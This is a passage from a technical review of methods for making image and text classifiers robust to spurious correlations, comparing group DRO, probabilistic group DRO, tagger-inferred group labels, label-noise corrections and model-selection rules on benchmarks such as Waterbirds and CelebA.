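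In the training set, the background and the object each match the class 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, exactly one conflicts in 9.5%, and both conflict in 0.25%. According to the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma*, each class has 4,000 training images, so both conflict in only ten images per class.

Li and colleagues trained classifiers with true labels for both attributes or for only one. The next table shows test accuracy in percent, calculated from the gaps they report. "Average" is the mean accuracy across groups, weighted by their frequency in training.

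| | Average | Unusual background only | Unusual object only | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Subsampling, both labels | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Subsampling, background labels | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
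| Subsampling, object labels | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| DFR, background labels | 97.4 | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
| DFR, object labels | 97.4 | 78.3 | 88.8 | 32.5 |

In every case, using labels for one attribute improved accuracy on images where only that attribute was unusual and lowered accuracy on images where only the other attribute was unusual. With group DRO and background labels, accuracy fell by 17 points on images with an unusual object. The changes were much smaller with DFR.

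Labels for both attributes largely avoid this trade-off, but subsampling by all eight groups leaves only about 80 training images, which probably explains its low average accuracy of 71.1%.

Background labels can't correct the other shortcut because group DRO can only reweight whole background groups. The two attributes are independent, so images with an unusual object make up about 5% of every background group in a class, and their weighted share of the class stays at about 5% whatever weights group DRO assigns.

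Li and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that correcting one shortcut increases reliance on the other. But part of the drop would occur even without such an increase. When only the object is unusual, the background still indicates the right class and can partly offset the object's influence, and a classifier that has learned to ignore backgrounds can't use it that way.

If the model ignores them, its accuracy on images with an unusual object should no longer depend on the background. After subsampling with background labels, accuracy on these images is 56.2% for usual backgrounds and 56.8% for unusual ones, which fits this prediction.

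Subsampling with object labels gives stronger evidence of increased reliance on the background. When only the background is misleading, the classifier classifies 32.9% of images correctly, hardly more than the original classifier did when both attributes were misleading. It may also have become worse at recognising cars, because subsampling leaves only about 800 training images.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports a test set of 1,000 images, so each of the last three columns covers only about 250. An accuracy of 70% on 250 images has a standard error of about three percentage points, which is too small to explain the larger drops.

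A developer who looks only at worst-group accuracy can miss this kind of harm. With group DRO and background labels, the lowest group accuracy, on images where both attributes are unusual, rose from about 28% to 40%. But accuracy fell 17 points on images where only the object is unusual, which are 19 times as common in the training set.

Inferring the groups from a classifier's mistakes doesn't reliably solve the problem, because networks learn the background and object shortcuts at different speeds. After one pass through the data, the classifier's predictions matched the background on 82.6% of validation images and the object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When Just Train Twice used the mistakes from the first pass, the accuracy gap shrank for unusual backgrounds and grew for unusual objects. When it used the mistakes from the second pass, the gap grew for unusual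 backgrounds and shrank for unusual objects. A captioner that describes the mistakes of a partly trained classifier might likewise name a different attribute depending on when training stopped.

### An accurate description of the wrong attribute

A description can also identify the failing group correctly without naming the cause of the failures. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chest X-ray classifier that was more accurate for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex didn't help. Later work traced the gap to the classifier's use of chest drains and heart monitor wires as shortcuts, which weren't equally common in men and women.

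They recreated this situation in four image and text datasets. A shortcut holds for 95% of the training examples in one subgroup, such as women, and for 80% in the other. The subgroups and classes are equally large, so grouping by subgroup and class gives four equal groups. Balanced sampling therefore leaves the share of examples that break the shortcut at 12.5%. Group DRO can raise this share to at most 20%, by training only on the second subgroup.

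Alloula and colleagues compared 15 groupings for group DRO and balanced sampling, including some in which they corrupted 1% to 50% of the group labels. Some groupings gave much better results than ordinary training, and others gave worse results. The researchers link a grouping's success to how closely reweighting its groups can make the training data match the unbiased test data, and they conclude that a gap in accuracy between groups isn't sufficient reason to retrain on those groups. The description "women" could therefore describe a classifier's failures accurately and still be a poor basis for retraining.

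Sometimes the validation images don't contain the shortcut. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark, which classifiers use to recognise the class. Adding a similar watermark to all the validation images lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. None of the original validation images of cartons has the watermark, and the network recognises only 48% of them. A captioner comparing the failures with the successes would therefore have no evidence of the watermark.

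## Retraining methods that tolerate wrong group labels

If someone has named the right attribute and the tagger only makes mistakes in applying it, a developer can limit the damage by using the tags more cautiously or improving them before retraining. But if nobody has noticed an attribute, such as a watermark, nobody can tag it, and reweighting the training examples won't reveal it.

### Counting an image towards two groups

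Group DRO normally places each image in one group, even if the tagger gave the two backgrounds almost equal probabilities. In probabilistic group DRO (PG-DRO), the method that Ghosal and Li introduced, an image counts towards each group of its class in proportion to the tagger's probability. If $Q_{ig}$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{\frac{1}{\tilde{n}_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{ig}\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde{n}_g}}\right\}, \qquad \tilde{n}_g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{ig}$$

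An example has zero probability of belonging to a group from another class, since the developer already has its class label. The group size $\tilde{n}_g$ is now a sum of probabilities, and the last term is the usual correction for small groups. If every probability is zero or one, this is ordinary group DRO.

For example, the tagger might give "land" 60% and "water" 40% for a photograph of a waterbird on a lake with a wooded shore. If the classifier's loss on the image is 2, the image adds 1.2 to the total loss for waterbirds on land and 0.8 to the total loss for waterbirds on water. With group sizes of 80 and 1,033, it adds 0.015 to the first group's average loss and less than 0.001 to the second's.

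PG-DRO differs most from hard tags, which assign one value per image, when the probability is near 50%. Suppose group DRO currently gives the waterbirds on land half of the total weight and the waterbirds on water a tenth. With hard tags and the same group sizes, the image gets about 65 times as much weight if it is tagged "land" as if it is tagged "water", and a tiny change in similarity can flip the tag. With PG-DRO, lowering the probability of "land" from 51% to 49% reduces the image's weight by only about 4%.

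Ghosal and Li compared hard tags with probabilities from the same taggers. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with hard tags before the slash and probabilities after it.

| Source of tags | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.6 / 89.4 | 87.8 / 88.8 |
| Tagger trained on 5% of validation labels | 87.5 / 89.2 | 87.5 / 89.4 |
| Tagger trained on all validation labels | 88.0 / 91.0 | 88.6 / 90.0 |

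Group DRO with true labels reached 90.7% on Waterbirds and 88.7% on CelebA. Using CLIP's probabilities instead of its hard tags closed 58% of the gap to these accuracies on Waterbirds and all of it on CelebA.

Each of these gains is small. If the worst groups are waterbirds on land and blond men, the gains with CLIP correspond to about 12 of 642 test images on Waterbirds and two of 180 on CelebA. The stronger evidence is that probabilities did better in all six comparisons. Tuning may still explain part of the advantage, because tuning $C$ added 5.1 points on Waterbirds, and Ghosal and Li describe doing so only for PG-DRO. They also state that PG-DRO works better with CLIP than with the tagger trained on 5% of the labels, but it did slightly worse with CLIP on CelebA.

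CLIP tagged 83.9% of the waterbirds on land correctly, its lowest accuracy for any group, and at least 97% of both majority groups. The results of Jiang and colleagues imply that the highest error rate was in a majority group instead, so the pattern may depend on the prompts or the version of CLIP. Based on these accuracies, about 72% of the images that CLIP tagged as waterbirds on land belonged in that group, compared with about 36% for the tagger trained on 5% of the labels. With hard tags, the two taggers led to almost the same worst-group accuracy. This fits the argument that group DRO can make up for low purity by giving the inferred group more weight.

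On text, PG-DRO used a tagger trained on the validation labels and reached 78.9% on MultiNLI and 73.6% on CivilComments, compared with 77.5% and 69.1% for group DRO with true labels. The lead on CivilComments is too large to be explained by random variation between runs. But Ghosal and Li didn't test hard tags from the same tagger on these datasets, so it is unclear how much the probabilities contributed.

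### Badly calibrated probabilities

A tagger is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 70% of the images it gives a 70% probability of land should show land. Ghosal and Li didn't test PG-DRO with badly calibrated probabilities, but its objective implies that it would lose its advantage with an overconfident tagger. Such a tagger gives probabilities close to zero or one, so PG-DRO would behave like group DRO with hard tags.

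PG-DRO can do worse than a method that uses hard tags when the tagger is underconfident. Suppose a tagger gives the correct background a probability of 90% for every waterbird, so that its hard tags would all be right. PG-DRO then counts each of the 1,057 waterbirds on water as a tenth of a waterbird on land, and together they outweigh the 56 waterbirds actually on land by about two to one. If the tagger gave the correct background a probability of only 52%, those 56 would make up 5.4% of the inferred group, barely above their 5.0% share of all waterbirds. PG-DRO would then do little more than balance the classes.

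Probabilities can also be wrong because they ignore how rare a group is. Ghosal and Li trained their own tagger on the evenly split Waterbirds validation set, but water is 19 times as common as land among the waterbirds in the training set. By Bayes' rule, if the tagger gives one of these birds a 95% probability of land, the corrected probability is about 50%. Ghosal and Li don't describe making this correction, but the probabilities still worked better than hard tags, so PG-DRO doesn't seem to need perfect calibration. A developer using CLIP can improve the calibration by adjusting the softmax scale until the probabilities match a hand-labelled sample.

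PG-DRO therefore addresses tagging errors when the tagger gives the wrong label an intermediate probability. It can't help when the tagger gives the wrong label a probability near 1, for example because it doesn't recognise a slang term, or when the description names the wrong attribute. It may reduce the effect of a level-of-detail error, because a broadleaf forest might get an intermediate probability for "bamboo" and still count partly towards the land group.

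### Preparing for the worst grouping

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) allows for wrong labels falling on the examples where they do the most harm. The classifier has to treat groups of people fairly, for instance by recognising a similar share of the positive cases in every racial group. The group labels may come from unreliable surveys or from another model.

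Let $p_g$ be the distribution of examples in a true group and $\hat{p}_g$ the distribution in the matching inferred group. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of examples. Wang and colleagues prove that if this distance is at most $\gamma_g$, a classifier that meets a fairness requirement on the inferred group misses it by at most $\gamma_g$ on the true one. The same argument applies to error rates:

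$$\text{error in true group } g \;\le\; \text{error in inferred group } g + \gamma_g$$

To meet the requirement on the true groups as well, they optimise against every distribution within that distance:

$$\min_\theta f(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\tilde{p}_g:\, \text{TV}(\tilde{p}_g,\, \hat{p}_g) \le \gamma_g} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{p}_g}\left[h(\theta; x, y)\right] \le 0 \quad \text{for every } g$$

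Here $f$ is the average training loss, and the expected value of $h$ is positive if the classifier breaks the requirement. For example, suppose a classifier misclassifies 15 of the 100 examples in an inferred group and $\gamma_g$ is 0.1. The worst distribution moves a tenth of the group's weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, which raises the error rate from 15% to 25%.

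The developer needs a value for $\gamma_g$. Wang and colleagues show that the fraction of a true group's images with wrong group labels is a large enough value, but only if the inferred group is the same size as the true one, which is usually not the case for a rare group. For example, if the minority group makes up 5% of the images and 5% of all images are mistagged at random, the inferred minority group is almost twice as large as the true one, and only half of its images belong there. The distance can then be about 0.5 instead of 0.05, so 90% accuracy on the inferred group guarantees only about 40% on the true one.

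Wang and colleagues also tested a less cautious approach, soft assignment, which uses a sample with both true and inferred labels to estimate how often each inferred label corresponds to each true group. For example, if 20% of the people labelled "black" are white, the method accounts for the different ways those 20% could be spread across the classes and predictions. This rules out many groupings that the distance bound allows.

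Wang and colleagues tested both approaches with linear classifiers on two datasets. The Adult dataset has 48,842 people, grouped by race, and the task is to predict whether they earn over $50,000. The Credit dataset has 30,000 people, grouped by education, and the task is to predict whether they default. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the group labels at random. The table shows the overall error rate in percent. With the true group labels, the error rate was 14.6% on Adult and 18.0% on Credit.

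| Wrong group labels | Adult, distance bound | Adult, soft assignment | Credit, distance bound | Credit, soft assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2 | 14.8 | 20.6 | 18.2 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 15.7 | 20.9 | 18.2 |
| 30% | 21.6 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 19.8 |
| 40% | 20.9 | 18.8 | 21.0 | 21.3 |
| 50% | 21.9 | 21.8 | 21.1 | 21.1 |

With 20% of the group labels wrong on Adult, the distance bound lowered average accuracy by more than five points and soft assignment lowered it by about one. Neither approach exceeded the permitted gap between groups by more than 0.4 points on average. Classifiers trained as if the group labels were correct kept a low error rate, but they violated the requirement by more and more as the share of wrong labels grew. Meeting the requirement doesn't show that a classifier is useful, since one that predicts "no" for everyone also meets it by recognising no positive cases in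 any group.

Unlike PG-DRO, the distance bound covers confident tagging errors and errors that depend on the example. For the comments with an unrecognised slang term, the worst distribution could put weight on the 15 that the tagger missed, but it could equally put weight on comments with wrong class labels, which also have high losses. In principle, the bound also covers level-of-detail errors, but if "bamboo" leaves out half of the land backgrounds, $\gamma_g$ has to be about 0.5. With a wrong attribute, the distance would usually be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

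### Training the tagger on a few true labels

More accurate tags avoid much of this problem. In *Spread Spurious Attribute*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) train a tagger on a small set of examples with true attribute labels and a large set without them. When the tagger's confidence on an unlabelled example exceeds a threshold, they treat its prediction as a label and keep training on it. They then use the final tags for group DRO.

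When every group has the same threshold, the large groups dominate the tagger's training. In one experiment on CelebA, 45,897 non-blond women but only 712 blond men passed the threshold. Nam and colleagues therefore raise the thresholds for the larger groups until each group contributes a similar number of examples. In the same experiment, this left between 501 and 716 examples from each group.

The next table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The middle two columns differ in how much of the validation set had true group labels, and the last column shows results when the training set had them too.

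| | All validation labels | 5% of validation labels | Group DRO, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.0 ± 0.6 | 87.1 ± 0.7 | 89.2 ± 0.2 |
| CelebA | 89.8 ± 1.3 | 86.7 ± 1.1 | 88.5 ± 1.2 |
| MultiNLI | 76.6 ± 0.7 | 76.5 ± 1.9 | 76.6 ± 0.4 |
| CivilComments | 69.9 ± 2.0 | 69.5 ± 1.2 | 69.1 ± 1.5 |

The method matches group DRO with true labels on every dataset when it uses all the validation labels. With 5% of them, it loses about two points on each image dataset and almost nothing on text. On CelebA, that 5% includes eight blond men, and Nam and colleagues used only four of them to train the tagger. Using 10% of the labels brought the results back to 88.9% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA.

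Separate thresholds can lower a group's purity, a drawback that Nam and colleagues don't discuss. On CelebA, with 5% of the labels, the separate thresholds raised the tagger's accuracy on blond men from 67.8% to 75.7% but lowered it on blond women from 98.4% to 92.7%. If those rates hold for the whole training set, the tagger finds about 110 more blond men but wrongly adds about 1,300 more blond women to their group, and the group's purity falls from about 72% to 39%. A developer who plans to use simple reweighting, which can't compensate for low purity as group DRO can, might do better with a single threshold.

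Ghosal and Li combined PG-DRO with this kind of tagger. With 5% of the labels, using probabilities instead of hard tags raised worst-group accuracy from 87.1% to 89.2% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, although they took the hard-tag results from Nam and colleagues. In their measurements, tagging Waterbirds took 7.3 hours with the semi-supervised tagger and 0.2 hours with CLIP. A developer who already has CLIP's tags can instead use a small labelled sample to move the cut-off between "land" and "water", which takes less time than semi-supervised tagging.

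True labels help with both tagging errors and level-of-detail errors, because the tagger learns the attribute from examples instead of from a phrase. If annotators mark both bamboo and broadleaf forests as land, the tagger can learn "land" even if the original description was "bamboo". But someone still has to decide which attribute to annotate.

### Finding the groups by comparing two datasets

In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, Han and Zou (2024) try to infer more accurate groups without naming the spurious attribute or labelling any examples with it. A spurious attribute's correlation with the class can differ between datasets, and they use this difference to infer the groups. In the Waterbirds training set, for example, waterbirds appear in 85% of the images with water backgrounds and 2% of those with land backgrounds. In the validation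 set, they appear in about 22% of each.

Their method, GIC, trains a tagger whose output $\hat{a}$ predicts the class $y$ in the training set but has a different relationship with it in a comparison set:

$$\max_w \; I(y; \hat{a}) + \gamma\,\text{KL}\left(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat{a}) \,\Vert\, P_{\text{comp}}(y \mid \hat{a})\right)$$

Here $w$ stands for the tagger's parameters, $I$ is mutual information, KL measures how much two distributions differ, and $\gamma$ balances the two terms. Without the KL term, the tagger could learn to recognise the bird. A feature that determines the class, and so predicts it perfectly in both datasets, adds nothing to the KL term.

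Han and Zou report that GIC finds more of each group's members than earlier methods, with fewer wrong inclusions, and that it improves worst-group accuracy with several kinds of retraining. It worked best with Mixup, which trains on blends of examples from different groups, and almost matched the results with true labels. GIC sometimes grouped similar-looking images that human labels placed in different groups. With Mixup, these apparent mistakes could lead to better worst-group accuracy than the human labels did.

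The comparison set can be a validation set, an unlabelled sample of test data or an unevenly resampled part of the training set. Han and Zou say that obtaining it requires no assumptions, but its group proportions must differ from the training set's, or the KL term won't separate the background from the bird. A change in class proportions could also cause the tagger to make errors. If waterbirds are more common in the comparison set, a feature that only predicts the class well, such as webbed feet, will have a different relationship with the class there too.

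GIC can address a wrong-attribute error because it doesn't start from a description. PG-DRO and the methods of Wang and colleagues only change how much weight the examples in given groups receive, so they can't supply an attribute that nobody named. GIC can find such an attribute if its link with the class differs between the two datasets, but it doesn't name the groups it produces. A person would still have to look at the images to judge whether the attribute is spurious.

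### When the examples within a group change

In 2025, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* extended group DRO to cover changes in a group's makeup between training and testing. An ambiguity set is the collection of distributions against which a method optimises. For group DRO, it contains every mixture of the groups but leaves the examples within each group unchanged. The extension also lets each example's features move by up to a distance $\epsilon_g$:

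$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \max_{Q_g:\, W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \epsilon_g} \mathbb{E}_{Q_g}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right], \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

$P_g$ is the distribution of the group's training examples, and $W_\infty$ is a Wasserstein distance, which here limits how far any single example can move in the space of the network's last-layer features, while its class stays fixed. Because $\epsilon_g$ is smaller for larger groups, waterbirds on land can move about eight times as far as landbirds on land. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives ordinary group DRO.

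The approach of Wang and colleagues can only reweight examples already in the dataset, whereas this method also prepares the classifier for features that no training example has. The paper reports that the method performed well in the test that changed the mix of species in the Waterbirds minority group, and that it outperformed earlier methods on the standard benchmarks.

The method isn't designed for wrong group labels. If the tagger puts an image of a waterbird on water in the land group, the image stays in that group, and shifting its features slightly is unlikely to make the water resemble a forest. The method might help when a description is too narrow. If the inferred land group contains only bamboo forests, some of the shifted features may resemble those of broadleaf forests, although the paper doesn't test this.

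### Wrong class labels need a different remedy

Some papers with "label noise" in their titles deal with wrong class labels, such as a landbird labelled as a waterbird, instead of wrong group labels. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) corrects class labels before retraining the last layer. It replaces each example's class label with the most common one among its nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, about 80% of an example's neighbours should still have the right label, so this corrects most errors.

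They tested this with RAD, which tends to mistake examples with wrong class labels for minority examples. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent as they flipped more of the class labels. The subsampling rows use true group labels and no label spreading.

| | 0% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, RAD | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 |
| Waterbirds, RAD after label spreading | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 |
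| Waterbirds, subsampling by group | 92.3 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 78.1 |
| CelebA, RAD | 83.9 | 81.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CelebA, RAD after label spreading | 83.9 | 83.2 | 82.3 | 79.5 |
| CelebA, subsampling by group | 85.7 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 83.1 |

Label spreading keeps RAD from collapsing and does almost no harm when the labels are correct. However, the test conditions were favourable, because the network had learned its features from correct class labels and Stromberg and colleagues tuned the methods on correctly labelled data.

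They advise against expecting label spreading to work as well on group labels as on class labels. Ordinary training makes examples of the same class cluster together, but not examples with the same background. If the 20 nearest neighbours of a waterbird on land were a random selection of waterbirds from the training set, about 19 of them would be on water, and a vote among them would change a correct "land" tag to "water". Label spreading therefore addresses none of the three kinds of error in inferred group labels, and it could erase the minority group. A tagger trained on the attribute itself, like the one Nam and colleagues use, should produce features that separate the backgrounds better.

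In radiology, reports can supply both the class and the attribute, so a developer may need to correct both labels. Label spreading could correct isolated mistakes in the class labels, but it would work less well if similar patients share the same mistake. For example, if radiologists write only "no change" in many follow-up reports, an X-ray of a treated pneumothorax may have neighbours with the same wrong label, and a vote among them would keep that label.

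## Choosing models and comparing methods without true group labels

Stromberg and colleagues tuned label spreading on correctly labelled data, and most of the other methods so far also had some true labels for tuning. Even when training doesn't use these labels, they affect which model is chosen. A developer who retrains a classifier tries several learning rates and penalties, saves the network after each pass through the data, and can easily end up with hundreds of candidates. The developer then usually keeps the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with true group labels.

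### What true validation labels add

Average accuracy is a poor substitute for worst-group accuracy because rare groups barely affect it. If a validation set has the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, raising accuracy on waterbirds on land from 60% to 90% adds only 0.35 points to the average. Losing half a point on landbirds on land would cancel that gain.

Liu and colleagues measured how the selection rule affects Just Train Twice and two other methods that don't train on group labels. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over a fixed fraction of the training examples, those with the highest losses. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that are difficult for the biased network. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent, with selection by average validation accuracy before the slash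 and by worst-group validation accuracy after it.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 / 75.9 | 36.1 / 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 / 78.0 | 24.4 / 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 / 86.7 | 40.6 / 81.1 |
| Ordinary training | – / 72.6 | – / 47.2 |

Selecting by average accuracy lowers worst-group accuracy by 14 to 34 points on Waterbirds and 28 to 53 on CelebA. All three methods then do worse than ordinary training tuned with group labels, so the selection rule mattered more here than the training method. Liu and colleagues found that selecting by average accuracy typically led to weaker penalties and longer training, settings that let a network memorise rare examples.

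A small validation set with group labels may be enough for choosing a model. Just Train Twice, tuned on a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set, reached worst-group accuracies of 84.0%, 86.9% and 76.0%. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy stayed between 81.1% and 82.2%. The rise from 84.0% to 86.9% with fewer labels suggests that chance accounts for differences of a few points. A twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set contains only about seven waterbirds on land, so a single image changes that group's accuracy by about 15 points.

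A tenth of the set is 119 images, which a person could label in minutes. This sample contains about 13 waterbirds on land, but at the training set's proportions a developer would have to label about 1,100 random images to find that many.

The same few labels can also train a tagger, which makes comparisons harder to interpret. Ghosal and Li report that PG-DRO leads Just Train Twice by 13 points when both methods use 5% of the Waterbirds validation labels, or 60 images. Just Train Twice used these images only to choose its settings, while PG-DRO used them to train its tagger. Ghosal and Li don't say whether they also chose PG-DRO's settings on those 60 images alone. If they used the full validation set, part of the lead could come from better-chosen settings.

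### Selection without true group labels

Without attribute labels, each class counts as a single group, so worst-group accuracy becomes worst-class accuracy. *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark of methods for handling changes in group proportions, selects models by worst-class accuracy when the validation set has no attribute labels. It also cites earlier work in which selecting models by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 20%.

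How well worst-class accuracy works for choosing models depends on the validation set. A classifier that uses only the background gets about 50% of the waterbirds right in the standard Waterbirds validation set, so it would not be selected. If the validation set were as skewed as the training data, the same classifier would get 95% of them right. Good results with this selection method on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence that it works on an ordinary skewed dataset.

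On CelebA, men make up only 6% of the blond people in the validation set, so raising accuracy on blond men from 47% to 90% would raise accuracy on the blond class by less than three points. The rule could still help, because it favours classifiers that recognise blond hair more often, and some of that improvement should extend to men. In experiments by LaBonte and colleagues, balancing the classes alone raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 32 points.

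A developer with a tagger can also tag the validation set and select a model by its accuracy on the inferred groups, as Jiang and colleagues did for debiased prompt tuning. Using CLIP's tags for both training and selection lowered their score by only 0.6 points on Waterbirds and not at all on CelebA. Good tags can therefore be enough for both, at least when the developer already knows the attribute's name.

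The method of Zheng and colleagues, which forms groups from caption words, shows the effect of selection more directly because only the validation labels change. Without true group labels for validation, it lost 0.8 points on Waterbirds and 6.2 on CelebA. Selecting by average accuracy leads to much larger losses, but the CelebA loss is still larger than most differences between methods that infer groups from language.

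### What each method used

The next table lists how the researchers made the choices that their papers describe.

| | What they chose | Rule | Group labels behind the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Training settings | Worst-group validation accuracy | True |
| B2T | Training settings and epoch | Worst-group validation accuracy | Not stated, probably true |
| PG-DRO with CLIP tags | Final model | Worst-group validation accuracy | Not stated |
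| Clarify | Phrase and threshold for retraining | Error Score | None |
| Clarify, user study | Phrase included in the reported average | Worst-group accuracy | True |
| Clarify | Learning rate and stopping point | Not stated | Not stated |
| LADDER | Cut-off for the tags | Fixed at 0.5 | None |
| LADDER | Last layer for each test image | Highest hypothesis score | None |
| Debiased prompt tuning | Final model | Accuracy on the tagged validation set | Inferred by CLIP |

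For B2T, Kim and colleagues compared eight combinations of settings on Waterbirds and trained for 300 epochs, so the selection rule may have chosen from up to 2,400 candidate models. If the validation groups were the true ones, B2T's result shows that keywords can replace human labels in training, but it doesn't show that they can also replace them in model selection.

It is unclear whether PG-DRO with CLIP tags used true group labels for model selection. Ghosal and Li list it as using no group labels, but they list Just Train Twice as using validation labels, which it needs only for tuning. If they applied the same standard to both, they must have selected PG-DRO's final model using groups tagged by CLIP. However, when describing the selection rule, they mention only the validation set and don't say where its groups came from.

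In the appendix, Lee and colleagues say that Clarify retrains only with the phrase that has the highest Error Score. The user-study averages don't follow this rule, although it is the only one a developer without group labels could use.

Ghosh and colleagues use the same cut-off for LADDER's tags in every experiment, which avoids the need for true labels at that step.

### Scoring a classifier on its own tagger's groups

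Computing the final score on inferred groups is circular if the same tagger also produced the training groups. Retraining puts more weight on the images that the tagger placed in the small groups, including those it misplaced, and the classifier then scores higher for doing well on test images that the tagger misplaced in the same ways.

Suppose a validation set contains 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 on water, as in the training set. Classifier A correctly classifies 60% of those on land and 97% of those on water. Classifier B correctly classifies 70% and 85%, so among waterbirds it has the higher worst-group accuracy.

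Ghosal and Li measured the error rates of two taggers on Waterbirds. At those rates, CLIP would put 47 waterbirds on land and 18 on water into the inferred land group. A tagger trained on 5% of the validation labels would find more of the real members, 54 of the 56, but would add 98 waterbirds on water. If the tagging errors are random within each true group, the classifiers would have these accuracies, in percent:

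| | True waterbirds on land | Group tagged by CLIP | Group tagged by the trained tagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 60 | 70 | 84 |
| Classifier B | 70 | 74 | 80 |

Both taggers make both classifiers look better than they are. B still scores higher on the group CLIP tags, so CLIP's tags would be good enough for choosing between the two classifiers. With the trained tagger, the developer would choose A and report a worst-group accuracy of 84%, when the true figure is 60%. For model selection, keeping majority examples out of the tagged group is more useful than finding nearly all of the minority.

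High purity doesn't guarantee an accurate score either. The earlier tagger missed 15 of 50 comments about an identity because of a slang term, but all 35 comments it tagged belong to the group. If the classifier gets 33 of the tagged comments and three of the missed ones right, its accuracy is 94% on the inferred group and 72% on the true one.

The error can also go the other way, as it did with LADDER's tags for chest tubes. A comparison that used those tagged groups for the baseline accuracy and the evaluation labels for the final accuracy could show an improvement of nearly 30 points from the change of labels alone.

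The ImageNet experiment with Clarify is circular in this way. A different tagger for evaluation would help only if it made different mistakes. Two versions of CLIP might both confuse a wooded lakeshore with a forest, so labels from people are safer.

### Errors in the benchmark labels

The "true" group labels can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that noise in these labels may be why B2T's groups did slightly better than the true ones, but they don't give an error rate.

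Even a very low rate of labelling errors could matter on CelebA. The training set has about 67,000 men labelled as not blond and only 1,387 labelled as blond. If annotators had marked 0.2% of the non-blond men as blond, those mistakes would make up about a tenth of the "blond men" group. Mistakes in the gender label would have a similar effect, since there are 16 times as many blond women as blond men.

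In experiments by Stromberg and colleagues, flipping 5% of CelebA's gender labels lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.0 points with subsampling and 3.5 with reweighting. If the drop is proportional to the error rate, a 1% error rate would lower accuracy by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 points, about the size of B2T's 0.4-point lead. Label noise could therefore explain the lead, but only if CLIP made fewer mistakes than the annotators. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, the tags from CLIP's ResNet-50, which B2T uses for tagging, disagreed with the gender labels for 4.2% of one group. Someone would have to look at those images to find out whether the tag or the label was right in each case.

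That explanation works less well on other datasets. The attribute labels in Waterbirds come from how the images were built, and those in MultiNLI come from a word list, so annotators can't have got them wrong. PG-DRO still scored 1.4 points higher on MultiNLI than group DRO with true labels, so that lead must have another cause, such as tuning, the use of probabilities or chance.

Errors in the test labels can instead make a worse classifier score higher than a better one. If 5% of the test images labelled as blond men show men with brown hair, a classifier that recognises hair colour perfectly reaches only 95% on that group, while one that has learned the annotators' habits could score higher. Showing that inferred labels beat true ones therefore requires a test set that people have rechecked, preferably without seeing the original labels or the tags.

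### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To compare inferred labels with true ones, researchers should start from the same pretrained network, retrain the same layers, and use the same training, validation and test examples. The group definitions should also match, so results on four CivilComments groups should not be compared with results on 16.

Baselines copied from other papers can mislead even when the network and dataset match. With the same CLIP ResNet-50, Lee and colleagues quote a worst-group accuracy of 7.9% for ordinary training on Waterbirds but got 63.4% in their own run. With CLIP ViT-L/14, they quote 51.9% and 65.9% for two versions of deep feature reweighting but got 85.9% with their own. These gaps are far larger than any plausible effect of using inferred instead of true training labels.

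The selection rule should be the same for every method, and two versions of the comparison would be useful. The first would tune every method on true validation group labels, to measure how much errors in the training group labels reduce accuracy. The second would tune every method without true validation group labels, to show what a developer who has no group labels can expect. A method with true training group labels can still serve as a reference in the second version, but it should use the same validation rule as the others. If a method gets 120 hand-labelled images for tuning, its competitors should get the same 120, to use for tuning or for training a tagger.

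Methods should also get equal tuning effort. For PG-DRO on images, Ghosal and Li list three learning rates, three penalties and six values of the group-size adjustment, or 54 combinations if they tried them all. A method tuned over 54 settings has an advantage over one tuned over eight, even if both use the same selection rule. Idrissi and colleagues avoided this by giving every method 50 random settings. For language-based methods, the number of settings should include the prompts, keywords and thresholds the researchers tried.

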